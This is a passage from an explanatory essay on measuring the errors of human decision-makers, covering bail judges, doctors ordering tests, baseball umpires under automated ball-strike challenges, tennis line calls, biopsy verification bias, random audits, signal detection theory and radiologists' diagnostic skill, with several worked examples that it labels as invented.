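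A second check compared patients who arrived on different shifts, because the staff on some shifts order more tests than others and patients cannot easily choose which shift they get. Across all patients, arriving on a shift that tested more made no clear difference to health. Among high-risk patients, those who arrived during the shifts that tested most were 2.5 percentage points less likely to die in the following year, a reduction of 32 per cent. A hospital that looked only at the overall result might cut testing for everyone, including some patients who need it.

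Mullainathan and Obermeyer had ECG recordings for some patients but left them out of their main model. When they added the recordings, the predicted risk fell for 97.5 per cent of these patients, and for all of the highest-risk patients whom doctors had not tested. The doctors' apparent neglect was therefore partly due to information missing from the model. Estimating untested patients' results from those of tested patients would have exaggerated the doctors' errors.

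The number of missed tests remains uncertain. For every 1,000 patients whom doctors tested, between 156 and 995 others should have been tested, depending on the assumptions about which patients a better policy would test.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that doctors rely on too simple a picture of risk and give too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain. This resembles the New York judges' underreaction, since both groups seem to use less of the available information than they could.

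### Goals that the researcher left out

A judge can fail Rambachan's test without misjudging anybody's risk. For example, a judge who is reluctant to jail the parents of small children may release a high-risk parent and detain a lower-risk defendant without children. The test will count this as a reversal unless the researcher lets costs vary with parenthood. A failure therefore rejects the joint assumption that the judge estimates risk correctly and that the researcher has listed every characteristic that can affect costs.

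Rambachan recommends repeating the test with different lists. The results in New York were similar for all four lists, but none of them includes family circumstances. Another reply is that New York asks bail judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear, so a judge who is lenient towards parents would be departing from the rule, much as umpires did when they called low curveballs as balls. That would make the leniency a legal error, but a judge who knowingly departs from the rule has not made a prediction mistake.

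Kleinberg and colleagues faced the same objection, which they call *omitted payoff bias*. Judges might care more about violent crime than about missed court dates, or might want to avoid widening racial disparities. The researchers tested the goals they could measure and found that their algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while reducing racial disparities among the people in jail.

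Judges may have goals that the court does not share. A judge who releases someone who then commits a serious crime may face public anger, while few people notice a needless detention. According to Almog and colleagues, Albright (2026) found that recommendations to release defendants changed bail judges' decisions even when the information about risk stayed the same, perhaps because judges who follow a recommendation expect less blame if things go wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess (2025) similarly model an algorithm's recommendation as a default, with a penalty for departing from it. If fear of blame is part of *C* or *B*, the threshold can move even when the judge's beliefs about the defendant stay the same. A court that wants fewer needless detentions might then do better to change who takes the blame than to give judges more accurate predictions.

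### Outcomes that the records get wrong

Both bail studies simplify the decision. New York judges often set an amount of bail instead of choosing between release and jail, so a defendant may stay in jail because the judge overestimated what the defendant could pay. Rambachan ran a version of the test in which the mistake could concern either the defendant's ability to pay or the risk of missing court, and at least 32 per cent of the judges failed it.

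The limits on the missing outcomes also depend on judges seeing similar defendants. Rambachan's checks supported this for the full sample and for every subgroup except young Black defendants. That exception is a concern because many of the worst reversals involved Black defendants. He obtained similar results when he instead assumed that detained defendants' risk exceeded that of released defendants by at most a chosen factor, an assumption that does not rely on how cases reach judges.

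Errors in the recorded outcome are harder to correct. Suppose that 20 per cent of the people released in each of two neighbourhoods commit another crime, and the police arrest half of the offenders in one neighbourhood but only a quarter in the other. The recorded rearrest rates will be 10 and 5 per cent. A model trained on these records will rank people from the first neighbourhood as riskier, and a judge who correctly treats the two groups alike will seem to underreact to the difference in risk. Missing a court date leaves a clearer record than committing a crime, which is one reason to prefer it as the outcome.

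Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) point out that existing corrections for mismeasured outcomes ignore the decision's effect on the outcome. A heart patient may stay well because a test led to treatment, so good health afterwards does not show that the test was unnecessary. They developed a way to train models that corrects for both the mismeasurement and the decision's effect. Mullainathan and Obermeyer had a related worry, because they had measured the value of a test by the treatment that followed, and some of that treatment does no good if doctors treat too many people. The comparison between shifts avoids this problem because it counts deaths, regardless of test results or treatment.

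## Which decisions are checked

ABS tracks every pitch, but its ruling replaces the umpire's only when a player challenges the call. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,447 challenges up to 24 August 2026, of which 53.6 per cent succeeded. By the end of the regular season, players had won 5,686 of 10,557 challenges, or 53.9 per cent, according to KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*. The share of challenges that succeed, called the *overturn rate*, is much higher than the umpires' error rate, because umpires are wrong on fewer than one in ten called pitches.

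Players challenge very few calls, and they choose the ones they think are wrong. *Challenge or Pass?* (Pipping-Gamón, Sissman and colleagues, 2026) compiled 354,722 called pitches from the 2026 season that were eligible for review, including pitches thrown after a team had run out of challenges. Players challenged about 3 per cent of them. UmpScorecards' figures from before the season implied that umpires got roughly 8 per cent of calls wrong under the ABS zone. At that rate, umpires made about 28,400 mistakes on these pitches, and challenges corrected one in five. If umpires got only 6 per cent wrong, challenges corrected about 27 per cent of the mistakes.

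Let *e* be the umpires' error rate, *a* the share of wrong calls that players challenge, and *b* the share of correct calls that they challenge. Then:

overturn rate = ea / (ea + (1 − e)b)

With an error rate of 8 per cent, the season's totals give an *a* of about 20 per cent and a *b* of about 1.5 per cent. If umpires halved their error rate and players behaved as before, the overturn rate would fall to about 36 per cent. If umpires stayed the same but players challenged half as many correct calls, the overturn rate would rise to about 70 per cent. Players who could see exactly where every pitch went would win every challenge, so even the best umpire would have an overturn rate of 100 per cent.

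### Ranking umpires by overturn rate

News reports rank umpires by this rate anyway, which can put a better umpire below a worse one. In an invented example, Adams makes few mistakes, but they are obvious. Baker makes twice as many, mostly by margins too small for players to notice.

| | Adams | Baker |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Wrong calls | 200 (5%) | 400 (10%) |
| Wrong calls that players challenge | 60 | 60 |
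| Correct calls that players challenge | 40 | 60 |
| Overturn rate | 60% | 50% |

Umpires' actual overturn rates also depend heavily on luck. Among umpires who faced more than 100 challenges in 2026, Andy Fletcher had the highest rate, at 66.1 per cent of 121, and Jansen Visconti the lowest, at 42.2 per cent of 102. If 50 umpires each faced 110 challenges, and every challenge was 54 per cent likely to succeed, luck alone would typically put the highest umpire near 65 per cent and the lowest near 43, almost as far apart as Fletcher and Visconti.

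Early rankings are even less reliable. In FanSided's *ABS system update* (2026), published as the season entered May, Fletcher led with a success rate of 85.7 per cent on 28 challenges. If both sources counted challenges in the same way, his rate on the next 93 was about 60 per cent. In the first two rounds of the playoffs, players won 10 of 12 challenges against one umpire and lost both challenges against each of four others, according to KSL's *Hitters are winning more ABS challenges in the postseason*.

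A larger sample would reduce the effect of luck, but an umpire's overturn rate would still depend on who made the challenges. Catchers won 59 per cent of theirs over the season, batters 49 per cent and pitchers 40 per cent. Among teams, the Cincinnati Reds won 62 per cent and the Pittsburgh Pirates 47 per cent. Yandy Díaz of Tampa Bay came to bat 686 times without challenging a call, so no mistaken strike call against him could count towards an umpire's overturn rate. The Los Angeles Dodgers' manager barred one of his outfielders from challenging after a failed attempt in the playoffs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dodgers, Angels receive surprising report cards* (2026).

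Players won 61 per cent of their challenges in the first three innings but only 40 per cent in the ninth. A team with a challenge left in the ninth inning has little reason to save it, so players contest calls they are less sure about. The lower success rate therefore doesn't mean that umpires see better late in the game.

Baseball also lets teams request a video review of other decisions, such as whether a runner was safe. Teams won 52.9 per cent of these 1,294 challenges in 2026, almost the same as the rate for balls and strikes. This doesn't show that umpires are equally good at both tasks, since the rates may be similar only because of how sure teams want to be before they challenge. In 28.4 per cent of the video reviews, the original call stood because the evidence was not clear enough to reverse it. An overturn rate counts those calls as correct, although nobody established that they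 were.

### What challenges miss in tennis

The reconstructed tennis calls show directly how many mistakes players leave uncorrected. The table below uses counts from Almog and colleagues for balls within 100 millimetres of a line at the tournaments where players could challenge calls. The *correction fraction* is the share of initial errors that review finds and reverses.

| | Initial mistakes | Reversed by review | Correction fraction |
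|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken "in" calls | 879 | 297 | 33.8% |
| Mistaken "out" calls | 890 | 192 | 21.6% |
| Total | 1,769 | 489 | 27.6% |

Challenges therefore missed nearly three-quarters of the mistakes. A shortage of challenges does not explain this, because players very rarely used up their allowance.

The reversals also give a misleading picture of the kinds of mistakes officials make. Balls wrongly called in account for 61 per cent of the reversals but only about half of the mistakes, so a researcher who had only the successful challenges would overestimate how common this mistake is relative to wrongly calling balls out.

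Players may spot mistaken "in" calls more easily than mistaken "out" calls, because the ball usually lands on the challenger's side of the court. A player who objects to an "out" call has usually hit the ball from the other end. The reward can also differ, because reversing an "out" call may lead only to a replay of the point.

If we know the correction fractions, we can estimate the number of initial mistakes from the number of reversals. Suppose review at another tournament reverses 60 mistaken "in" calls and 40 mistaken "out" calls. Dividing by the fractions in the table gives about 178 and 185 initial mistakes. These estimates hold only if players at the new tournament challenge as readily and as accurately as those in the original data. In baseball, challenges rose from 3.76 a game in March to 4.61 in September of the same season, so a fraction measured in spring could be wrong by autumn.

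### How players decide what to challenge

A player has to believe a call is wrong before challenging it. In Mather's model of tennis, this happens when the player and the official judge the bounce differently. Both are usually right about balls that land far from the line, so challenges cluster near it. Challenged calls are therefore harder than the average call, in addition to being more likely to be wrong.

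The player must also decide whether the call is worth the risk of losing a challenge. In *On the Optimality of Line Call Challenges in Professional Tennis* (2012), Abramitzky and three colleagues modelled this as a choice between correcting the current call and saving the challenge for a later one. According to Lee and colleagues, players came close to the best strategy in that model.

Pipping-Gamón and colleagues apply the same reasoning to baseball. Let *q* be the probability that the call is wrong, *G* the number of runs a team can expect to gain from correcting it, and *L* the number it can expect to lose later by having one challenge fewer. A successful challenge costs nothing, so the player's threshold has the same form as the bail judge's, and a challenge is worth making when:

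q > L / (G + L)

In one game, the Kansas City batter Starling Marte took a called third strike that ended the inning with two runners on base. Tracking data put the pitch 2.4 inches outside the zone. A reversal would have loaded the bases and was worth 0.782 runs, while losing a challenge at that stage would have given up 0.090. Marte needed to be only 10.3 per cent sure that the call was wrong for a challenge to be worthwhile, but he didn't make one. In another game, Cincinnati's Nathaniel Lowe successfully challenged the first pitch he saw, with nobody on base. The reversal was worth 0.032 runs and a lost challenge would have given up 0.085, so he should have been at least 72.6 per cent sure. The official record therefore includes the mistaken call on Lowe, which hardly mattered, but doesn't show that the call on Marte was a mistake, though it probably mattered more.

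Teams recognise this trade-off. Atlanta's manager, Walt Weiss, told his players that "the lower the leverage, the more certainty you have to have", where leverage measures how much a play can affect the result of the game. But teams follow this rule only loosely. In Baseball-Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*, which covers the season up to June, the overturn rate was lowest in the highest-leverage situations, at 46.5 per cent, but did not fall steadily as leverage rose. In the ninth inning, teams with two challenges left succeeded 36 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for teams with one left, as we would expect if teams with two had less to lose. In the sixth inning the two rates were almost identical.

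The number of challenges left had little effect in Lee and colleagues' data either, except when a call already looked likely to be overturned. Many clear mistakes went uncontested in their sample of 146,725 calls that players could have challenged. When a pitch was between 1 and 3 inches on the wrong side of the boundary for the umpire's call, batters challenged only about 19 to 30 per cent of the time, and catchers and pitchers about 31 to 65 per cent. All of these misses exceed the three-quarters of an inch that the league's own standard allows umpires.

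Lee and colleagues then compared two predictions of whether ABS would overturn a call. One used the pitch's exact position relative to the zone, and the other used only information available to players at the time. Challenges followed the second prediction more closely. The challenge rate varied by about 21 percentage points over the middle of that prediction's range, compared with 6 for the first. However, a prediction based on exact position is probably uncertain only for pitches very close to the edge, which no player could tell apart. The comparison supports the idea that players are limited by what they can see, but it does little to explain why they ignore misses of 2 or 3 inches.

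Some of those omissions may be poor strategy. Pipping-Gamón and colleagues tested their rule on 983 games after the All-Star break, the mid-season pause in July. Correcting every mistake worth correcting would have gained 1.347 runs a game, of which players recovered 0.452 runs. The rule would have recovered 0.536 runs, assuming that players judged pitches no better than before. It would have made 6.14 challenges a game instead of 4.59, and its overturn rate would have been 43.8 per cent instead of 54.7. If teams adopted the rule, umpires would therefore appear to have improved by 11 percentage points even if their calls stayed the same.

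### Partial verification

Challenges are an example of *partial verification*, in which researchers or officials check only some decisions against the reference standard and do not choose them at random. The unchecked calls still have a right answer that someone could find, unlike the outcomes missing from bail data because of selective labels.

Doctors face the same problem when they evaluate a screening test. A biopsy can establish whether a patient has cancer, but it is invasive, so doctors mostly order it for patients whose screening test is positive. *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias* (Begg and Greenes, 1983) describes the resulting bias and a way to correct it. The figures below are invented.

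| | Positive test | Negative test |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 900 |
| Patients who have a biopsy | 90 | 90 |
| Cancers found | 60 | 3 |
| Estimated cancers among all patients | 67 | 30 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the test missed 3 of 63 cancers, or about 5 per cent. But doctors checked nine in ten of the positive results and only one in ten of the negative ones. Scaling up the positive and negative results separately to correct for this gives about 30 missed cancers out of 97, or 31 per cent. The uneven checking also inflates the false positive rate, which was 26 per cent among healthy patients who had a biopsy but only about 4 per cent among all healthy patients.

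The correction assumes that, among patients with the same test result, those who had a biopsy were no more likely to have cancer than those who did not. Researchers can relax this assumption by also grouping patients by age, symptoms or anything else in the records that influenced the doctor's choice. If doctors ordered biopsies for some patients with negative tests because they felt a lump, but did not record the lump, the correction will overestimate the cancers among the other patients with negative tests.

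Baseball challenges badly violate the assumption. Players challenge a call because something they saw made them think it was wrong, and the record does not include what they saw. Extrapolating from the challenged calls would imply that umpires also got about 54 per cent of the unchallenged ones wrong.

### Estimating the error rate from a random audit

Suppose an umpire makes 1,000 calls, and players challenge 40 of them and win 22. The umpire made at least 22 mistakes, but the other 960 calls could all be right or all be wrong, so the error rate could be anywhere from 2.2 to 98.2 per cent. Checking a random sample of the unchallenged calls would narrow this range without a model of why people challenge.

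An auditor now picks 96 of the 960 unchallenged calls at random and finds that 5 were wrong. Each audited call stands for ten unchallenged ones, so the estimate for that group is 50 mistakes. Adding the 22 that players found gives:

estimated mistakes = 22 + 960 × (5/96) = 72

The estimated error rate is 7.2 per cent, compared with an overturn rate of 55 per cent. The challenges found about 31 per cent of the estimated mistakes.

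Only the audited part of this estimate has sampling error, because the auditor does not need to guess about the 40 challenged calls. With *p* = 5/96, the standard error of the estimated number of mistakes is:

960 × √[p(1 − p)/96 × (1 − 96/960)] ≈ 21

The last factor allows for the auditor having checked a tenth of the group. A standard error of 21 mistakes is 2.1 percentage points, so the usual range of two standard errors either side of the estimate is about 3 to 11 per cent. That range is unreliable because the audit found only five mistakes. The Wilson interval, which works better with small counts, is 4.4 to 13.4 per cent. It rules out both 55 per cent and the 2.2 per cent we would get by assuming that players caught every mistake, but it is too wide to distinguish an average umpire from a good one.

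Halving the standard error would take an audit of about 295 calls. The auditor can also reduce it without making more checks, by choosing more of the calls that are likely to be wrong. Suppose that 360 of the unchallenged calls are close to the edge of the zone and contain 48 of the 50 mistakes. If the auditor checks 80 of these and 16 of the other 600, and scales up each group separately, the standard error falls from 21 mistakes to about 15 with the same 96 checks. The auditor still has to sample the easy calls, because leaving them out would mean assuming that the umpire got them all right.

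Such an audit is useful where each check takes an expert's time, as when a second radiologist rereads a scan. It is unnecessary in baseball, since cameras measure every pitch. The sample must be random within each group, and the auditor must decide every case in it. If the auditor skips the 10 hardest of the 96 calls, the estimate leaves out the calls the umpire was most likely to get wrong.

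## Separating where a judge draws the line from how well the judge sees

An audit can show that an umpire gets 7 per cent of calls wrong, but it doesn't show why. The umpire may see every pitch clearly and apply a zone that is an inch too wide, or may apply the right zone and often misjudge where the ball went. MLB could correct the first problem by telling the umpire to call a narrower zone, but an instruction won't help an umpire who often misjudges where the ball went.

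*Signal detection theory* separates these causes. It describes a judge by a *threshold*, the point at which the judge switches from one answer to the other, and by *discrimination*, how well the judge tells the two kinds of case apart wherever the threshold lies. Heeger's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces the idea with a radiologist looking for a tumour in a CT scan. Training may improve discrimination by helping the radiologist see more in the scan. A radiologist who worries about missing a tumour will lower the threshold and report fainter shadows.

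### Calculating the threshold and discrimination

Suppose every pitch gives the umpire an impression of how far inside the strike zone it was. The impression is imperfect, so a pitch that missed the zone sometimes seems further inside than one that clipped it. The simplest version of the theory assumes that impressions of pitches outside the zone follow a normal distribution, and impressions of pitches inside it follow another with the same spread and a higher average. The umpire calls a strike when the impression exceeds the threshold.

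The *hit rate*, H, is the share of inside pitches that the umpire calls strikes. The *false-alarm rate*, F, is the share of outside pitches that the umpire calls strikes. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, while better discrimination widens the gap between them.

We can use a function called z to convert each rate into a distance from the average of a normal distribution, measured in standard deviations. A share *p* of the distribution lies below z(*p*), so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

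Now measure everything in standard deviations from the average impression of an outside pitch. Let *k* be the threshold and d′ (pronounced "d-prime") the distance between the two averages. Then z(F) = −*k* and z(H) = d′ − *k*. Subtracting one from the other removes the threshold:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The threshold's distance from the midpoint between the two averages is *k* − d′/2, which we can also calculate from the two rates:

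c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The standard measures are d′, for how well an umpire tells strikes from balls, and c, for which call the umpire favours. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains how to compute both. An umpire with a d′ of zero does no better than guessing. A negative c means the umpire leans towards calling strikes, and a positive c towards calling balls.

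Two invented umpires show what an overall error rate can hide. Each judges equal numbers of inside and outside pitches.

| | Lopez | Novak |
|---|---|---|
| Inside pitches called strikes (H) | 81% | 93% |
| Outside pitches called strikes (F) | 19% | 31% |
| Error rate | 19% | 19% |
| d′ | 1.76 | 1.97 |
| c | 0 | −0.49 |

Novak sees pitches better than Lopez but calls too many strikes. Moving the threshold to the midpoint would reduce Novak's error rate to about 16 per cent. Lopez's threshold is already at the midpoint, so Lopez can improve only by seeing pitches better.

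If an umpire calls every pitch in the strike zone a strike, H is 100 per cent and z(H) is infinite, so analysts often add half a case to each count before calculating. If the two distributions have different spreads, d′ changes when the judge moves the threshold, even though the judge sees no better or worse.

A judge's d′ also depends on how hard the cases are. In tennis, an "in" call is the equivalent of a strike call. In the 109 matches where players could not challenge, officials judging balls within 100 millimetres of a line called "in" for 85 per cent of the balls that landed in and 12 per cent of those that landed out, which gives a d′ of 2.2. For balls within 20 millimetres, the same officials' rates were about 60 and 25 per cent, and their d′ was only 0.9.

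### When we know how far each ball was from the line

H and F sort pitches only into inside and outside. Tracking data also record how far each pitch was from the edge, so we can estimate how the chance of a strike call changes with distance. Flannagan, Mills and Goldstone (2024), in *The psychophysics of home plate umpire calls*, developed this approach using 3,001,019 calls that 121 umpires made between 2008 and 2015. They measured each pitch's distance from the centre of the zone. Lee and colleagues adapted the model to measure distance from each edge:

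chance of a strike call = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d + α)/σ))

Here *d* is the distance in inches from the correct edge, positive inside the zone and negative outside. The curve is *logistic*. The chance of a strike is 50 per cent where *d* = −α, so α gives the position of the boundary the umpire actually calls. If α is 0.5, the called boundary is half an inch outside the correct one. The *transition width*, σ, describes how gradually calls change from balls to strikes. The chance of a strike rises from 27 per cent at σ inches outside the called boundary to 73 per cent at σ inches inside it.

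The table shows what happens when an umpire with an α of 0.5 and a σ of 1 changes one or the other.

| Position of the pitch | α = 0.5, σ = 1 | Boundary moved: α = 0, σ = 1 | Sharper calls: α = 0.5, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 inch outside | 38% | 27% | 27% |
| On the edge | 62% | 50% | 73% |
| 1 inch inside | 82% | 73% | 95% |

Moving the boundary inwards reduces strike calls at every distance. Making the calls sharper reduces strike calls outside the called boundary and increases them inside it. For a pitch an inch outside, the two changes have the same effect, so we need calls at several distances to tell the changes apart.

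A small σ usually means that the umpire sees the ball's position accurately, but σ doesn't measure eyesight alone. An umpire who sees perfectly but shifts the boundary from pitch to pitch will also have a large σ. Errors in the tracking system increase σ too, although only slightly if they are a fraction of an inch.

Flannagan and colleagues found that the two properties can change separately. Umpires became roughly a third more consistent over the eight seasons, which corresponds to a narrower transition. The called zone also shrank from about 24 inches wide to 22.8, closer to the rulebook's 17. But umpires kept giving home pitchers a zone about 0.2 inches larger than the one they gave visiting pitchers. If this bias came from how umpires saw the ball, we would expect it to shrink as they saw more accurately. Flannagan and colleagues therefore suggest that it arises when umpires decide what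 to call, after they have seen the pitch.

### How the called zone changed in 2026

Lee and colleagues applied their model to 4,114,256 called pitches from 2015 to 24 August 2026. To compare seasons, they first had to correct for two changes in the records. MLB reported where a pitch crossed the front of the plate until 2026, when it switched to the middle. They used each earlier pitch's speed and acceleration to calculate where it crossed the middle. They also restored the umpire's original call wherever a challenge had reversed it.

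The study measured every season against the 2026 ABS zone but did not assume that umpires in earlier seasons were trying to call that zone. For each edge of the zone, it used pitches within 3 inches of the edge and left out those near a corner, where a second edge could also affect the call. That left 842,456 pitches. It estimated α and σ separately for each season and edge, adjusting for the umpire, the count of balls and strikes, and whether the batter and pitcher were left- or right-handed.

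Umpires had been changing for years, so a difference between 2025 and 2026 could come from an old trend rather than from ABS. The researchers therefore drew a straight line through the eleven seasons before ABS, extended it to 2026, and calculated a range that should contain a new season's value 95 per cent of the time.

The called boundary was farther in than the forecast range for the zone as a whole and for every edge except the top. The biggest differences were at the bottom and at the edge farthest from the batter, where umpires had been calling strikes farthest outside the ABS zone. But σ was close to its forecast at every edge. Umpires were calling the boundary more sharply than in 2015, but no more sharply than we would have expected without ABS.

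Some differences between situations remained after the change. Umpires still called the widest zone when the batter had three balls and no strikes, and the tightest when the batter had no balls and two strikes. They may be reluctant to make calls that end the batter's turn. Adjusting the zone this way could also improve accuracy, because a pitcher who is one ball away from a walk has a strong reason to throw a strike. A sensible judge who cannot see clearly will take that into account. Either way, the rules don't permit umpires to change the zone with the count. The called boundary was already tight with no balls and two strikes, so moving it inwards could take it farther from the ABS zone.

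Before 2026, umpires generally called a tighter strike zone for batters with several All-Star selections and tended to call a wider one for pitchers with several selections. These differences shrank in 2026, most clearly for batters, while σ continued its earlier trend for every group.

### Why the miscall rate can make umpires seem sharper

Lee and colleagues also counted mistakes against the ABS zone by pitch type. Near the edge, umpires miscalled 27.1 per cent of four-seam fastballs, the standard straight fastball, from 2015 to 2025, and 19.9 per cent in 2026. Almost all the improvement came from outside pitches. The table shows the earlier average and then the 2026 figure, with d′ calculated from the two rates.

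| | Outside pitches called strikes | Inside pitches called balls | d′ | σ, inches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-seam fastball | 41.9% → 25.0% | 15.3% → 15.4% | 1.2 → 1.7 | 1.00 → 0.82 |
| Changeup | 40.8% → 20.2% | 13.3% → 18.1% | 1.3 → 1.7 | 0.95 → 0.85 |
| Curveball | 43.5% → 29.2% | 14.3% → 15.5% | 1.2 → 1.6 | 1.00 → 0.94 |

For fastballs in 2026, H is 84.6 per cent and F is 25.0 per cent, so d′ is 1.02 + 0.67 = 1.69, up from 1.23. Taken alone, this 38 per cent rise suggests that umpires had become much better at seeing where the ball went. Their c also moved, from −0.41 to −0.17, which means they leaned less towards calling strikes.

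The fall in σ is too small to explain the rise in d′. If pitches landed evenly across the 3 inches on each side of a correctly placed boundary, reducing σ from 1.00 to 0.82 would raise d′ by only about 15 per cent. For curveballs, the fall in σ would raise d′ by about 5 per cent, but d′ rose by 27 per cent. Most of the drop in σ for fastballs also came before ABS, since the earlier figure is an average over eleven seasons in which σ was falling.

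Much of the remaining rise probably comes from pooling. The fastball rates combine pitches at different edges and counts, and the earlier rates also combine eleven seasons. If umpires use a different boundary in each of these situations, the combined calls look less consistent than the calls in any one of them.

In the invented example below, umpires have a σ of 1 inch at both the top and bottom edges of the zone. Their boundary for calling strikes starts 2 inches too low at the bottom and 1 inch too low at the top. They then correct the bottom boundary and leave the top one alone. Half the pitches come at each edge, and every pitch is an inch inside or an inch outside.

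| | Inside pitches called strikes | Outside pitches called strikes | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low edge, before | 95% | 73% | 1.1 |
| Low edge, after | 73% | 27% | 1.2 |
| High edge, before and after | 50% | 12% | 1.2 |
| Both edges combined, before | 73% | 43% | 0.8 |
| Both edges combined, after | 62% | 19% | 1.2 |

The combined d′ rises by nearly half even though σ hasn't changed at either edge. Before the correction, umpires usually called a strike on a low pitch that missed the zone by an inch, but called one only half the time on a high pitch an inch inside it. An analyst who ignored which edge each pitch was near would think the umpires could barely tell inside from outside. The small rise in d′ at the low edge occurs because the formula assumes a normal distribution while the example uses a logistic curve.

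Estimating α and σ separately for each edge and season avoids most of this problem. When only H and F are available, it is safest to calculate them within groups where the judge is likely to use the same threshold, such as one edge and one count.

The direction of a judge's apparent bias also depends on the reference standard. Near the edge of the strike zone, American umpires' mistakes were mostly pitches outside the zone that they called strikes. When Cho and Lee compared Korean umpires' calls from 2022 and 2023 with the machine zone their league later adopted, most of the disagreements were pitches inside the zone that umpires had called balls. Korea's machine zone is wider than the plate, so an umpire who used the same boundary in both countries would look stricter in Korea.

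### A new zone and a new review in the same season

The inward movement in 2026 was unusually large, but we can't say how much of it came from the fear of being overruled. MLB introduced player challenges and a new definition of the strike zone at the same time for every umpire, and umpires may have moved their boundary in response to either change or both. Lee and colleagues adjusted for differences between each season's official zone and the 2026 zone, but no group of umpires had the new zone without the challenges.

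Umpires briefly shifted their boundary after an overturned call, which suggests that review itself had some influence. But they may also still have been adjusting to the 2025 change in grading, which favoured ball calls. A straight trend line starting in 2015 would barely reflect a change that came in its last year.

These problems are less likely to affect the result for σ, because a new zone gives umpires a reason to move the boundary but no obvious way to see the ball better. Data from part of one season can't rule out a small improvement, or one that takes several years to appear.

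### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

Like a bail judge, a radiologist reading a chest X-ray for pneumonia has a threshold that depends on the harm from each kind of mistake. A false positive may lead to unnecessary antibiotics, while a false negative can leave a serious infection untreated. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, tested whether preferences about these harms could explain the differences in radiologists' diagnoses, or whether some radiologists were better at reading X-rays.

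The researchers used records from hospitals run by the US Veterans Health Administration. Within a hospital, the choice of radiologist depends largely on who is working when the X-ray arrives, so radiologists on similar shifts should see similar patients. They counted a false negative when a patient left without a diagnosis and other doctors found pneumonia soon afterwards.

Moving patients from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the share diagnosed from 8.9 to 12.3 per cent. In a similar comparison, missed cases ranged from 0.2 to 1.8 per cent of patients.

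Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed more patients also tended to miss more cases. Different thresholds alone can't produce this pattern. If radiologists differed only in their thresholds, each extra diagnosis would either catch a case that a stricter radiologist missed or label a healthy patient as ill. An increase of 3.4 percentage points in diagnoses would then reduce missed cases by between 0 and 3.4 points. The radiologists must therefore also have differed in skill.

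Less skilled radiologists may have good reason to diagnose disease more often. In another invented example, 5 per cent of patients have pneumonia, and Dr Hart and Dr Moss both consider a missed case seven times as bad as a false diagnosis. By the formula used for bail judges, each should diagnose pneumonia whenever its probability exceeds 1/(1 + 7), or 12.5 per cent. Hart has a d′ of 3 and Moss a d′ of 2. The table shows their results for 10,000 patients each.

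| | Dr Hart (d′ = 3) | Dr Moss (d′ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia found | 439 | 346 |
| Pneumonia missed | 61 | 154 |
| Healthy patients diagnosed | 317 | 636 |
| Total diagnosed | 756 | 982 |

Moss diagnoses 30 per cent more patients than Hart and misses two and a half times as many cases, although both doctors agree on how bad each kind of error is. Moss is unsure about more patients after reading their X-rays, and because missing a case is so harmful, it makes sense to diagnose many of these patients. If the hospital ordered Moss to diagnose only as many patients as Hart, Moss would miss even more cases. Chan and colleagues estimate that differences in skill explain 39 per cent of the variation in radiologists' diagnosis rates, and that improving skill would do more good than imposing a uniform guideline.

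The researchers couldn't calculate each radiologist's d′ directly because they had no direct count of false positives. Suppose a radiologist diagnoses pneumonia in 10 per cent of patients and misses it in another 1 per cent. If 4 per cent of patients have pneumonia, the radiologist found three-quarters of the cases and wrongly diagnosed 7.3 per cent of the healthy patients, which gives a d′ of 2.1. If 6 per cent have it, the same records give a d′ of 2.6. Without added assumptions, the data can therefore only narrow the range of possible values for skill and preferences.

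Some bail judges may be strict because they are poor at telling which defendants will miss court, so a high detention rate does not by itself show that a judge worries more than others about missed court dates.

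## How being measured changes the judge

A judge's threshold can also move because somebody has started checking the decisions. Officials who know that a machine may publicly reverse their calls might watch each ball more carefully. They might also relax, since the machine will catch some of their mistakes, or favour whichever call causes less trouble if it is wrong. Error rates from before the checking began could then be a poor guide to how the same officials judge afterwards.

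Almog and colleagues looked for such changes in tennis by comparing the officials' initial calls in the 109 matches without review and the 589 matches with it.

### More close balls called in

After review was introduced, officials called the closest balls in more often, so they made more mistakes on balls that landed just outside the line and fewer on those just inside it. The figures below adjust for ball speed, score, round and tournament level.

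| Where the ball landed | Change in the error rate, percentage points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 mm outside the line | +8.6 | −0.1 to +16.3 |
| Up to 20 mm inside the line | −4.1 | −11.4 to +4.0 |
| 20 to 40 mm inside the line | −7.7 | −13.6 to −1.3 |

The first row shows a large change, since before review, officials called only about 25 per cent of those balls in. But the first two ranges include zero, so neither change is conclusive alone. The evidence is stronger when we combine the rows. The change just outside the line exceeds the average of the two changes inside it by 14.5 points, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3.4 per cent of the time (p = 0.034).

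Mistakes rose on one side of the line and fell on the other, which suggests that officials changed their threshold for calling a ball out. If they had only become more or less careful, mistakes would have changed in the same direction on both sides. Among balls within 20 millimetres of the line, the adjusted share that officials called in rose from 42.8 to 49.0 per cent. Slightly more than half of these balls had landed in before review was introduced, so the change reduced the officials' tendency to call close balls out.

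The change seems to have been gradual. The share of "in" calls had been falling by about 0.6 points a month before review and rose by about 0.6 points a month afterwards. A leading tennis official of the time told the researchers that nobody had instructed umpires to make more "in" calls.

### Only seven tournaments without review

The matches without review come from only seven tournaments, nearly all of them earlier than the tournaments with it, and review was not assigned at random. Anything else that made officials readier to call balls in during those years would therefore look like an effect of review. The official the researchers consulted said the umpires' training, the pool of umpires and the positions of the line judges had stayed much the same, but the data can't confirm this because they don't identify the umpires.

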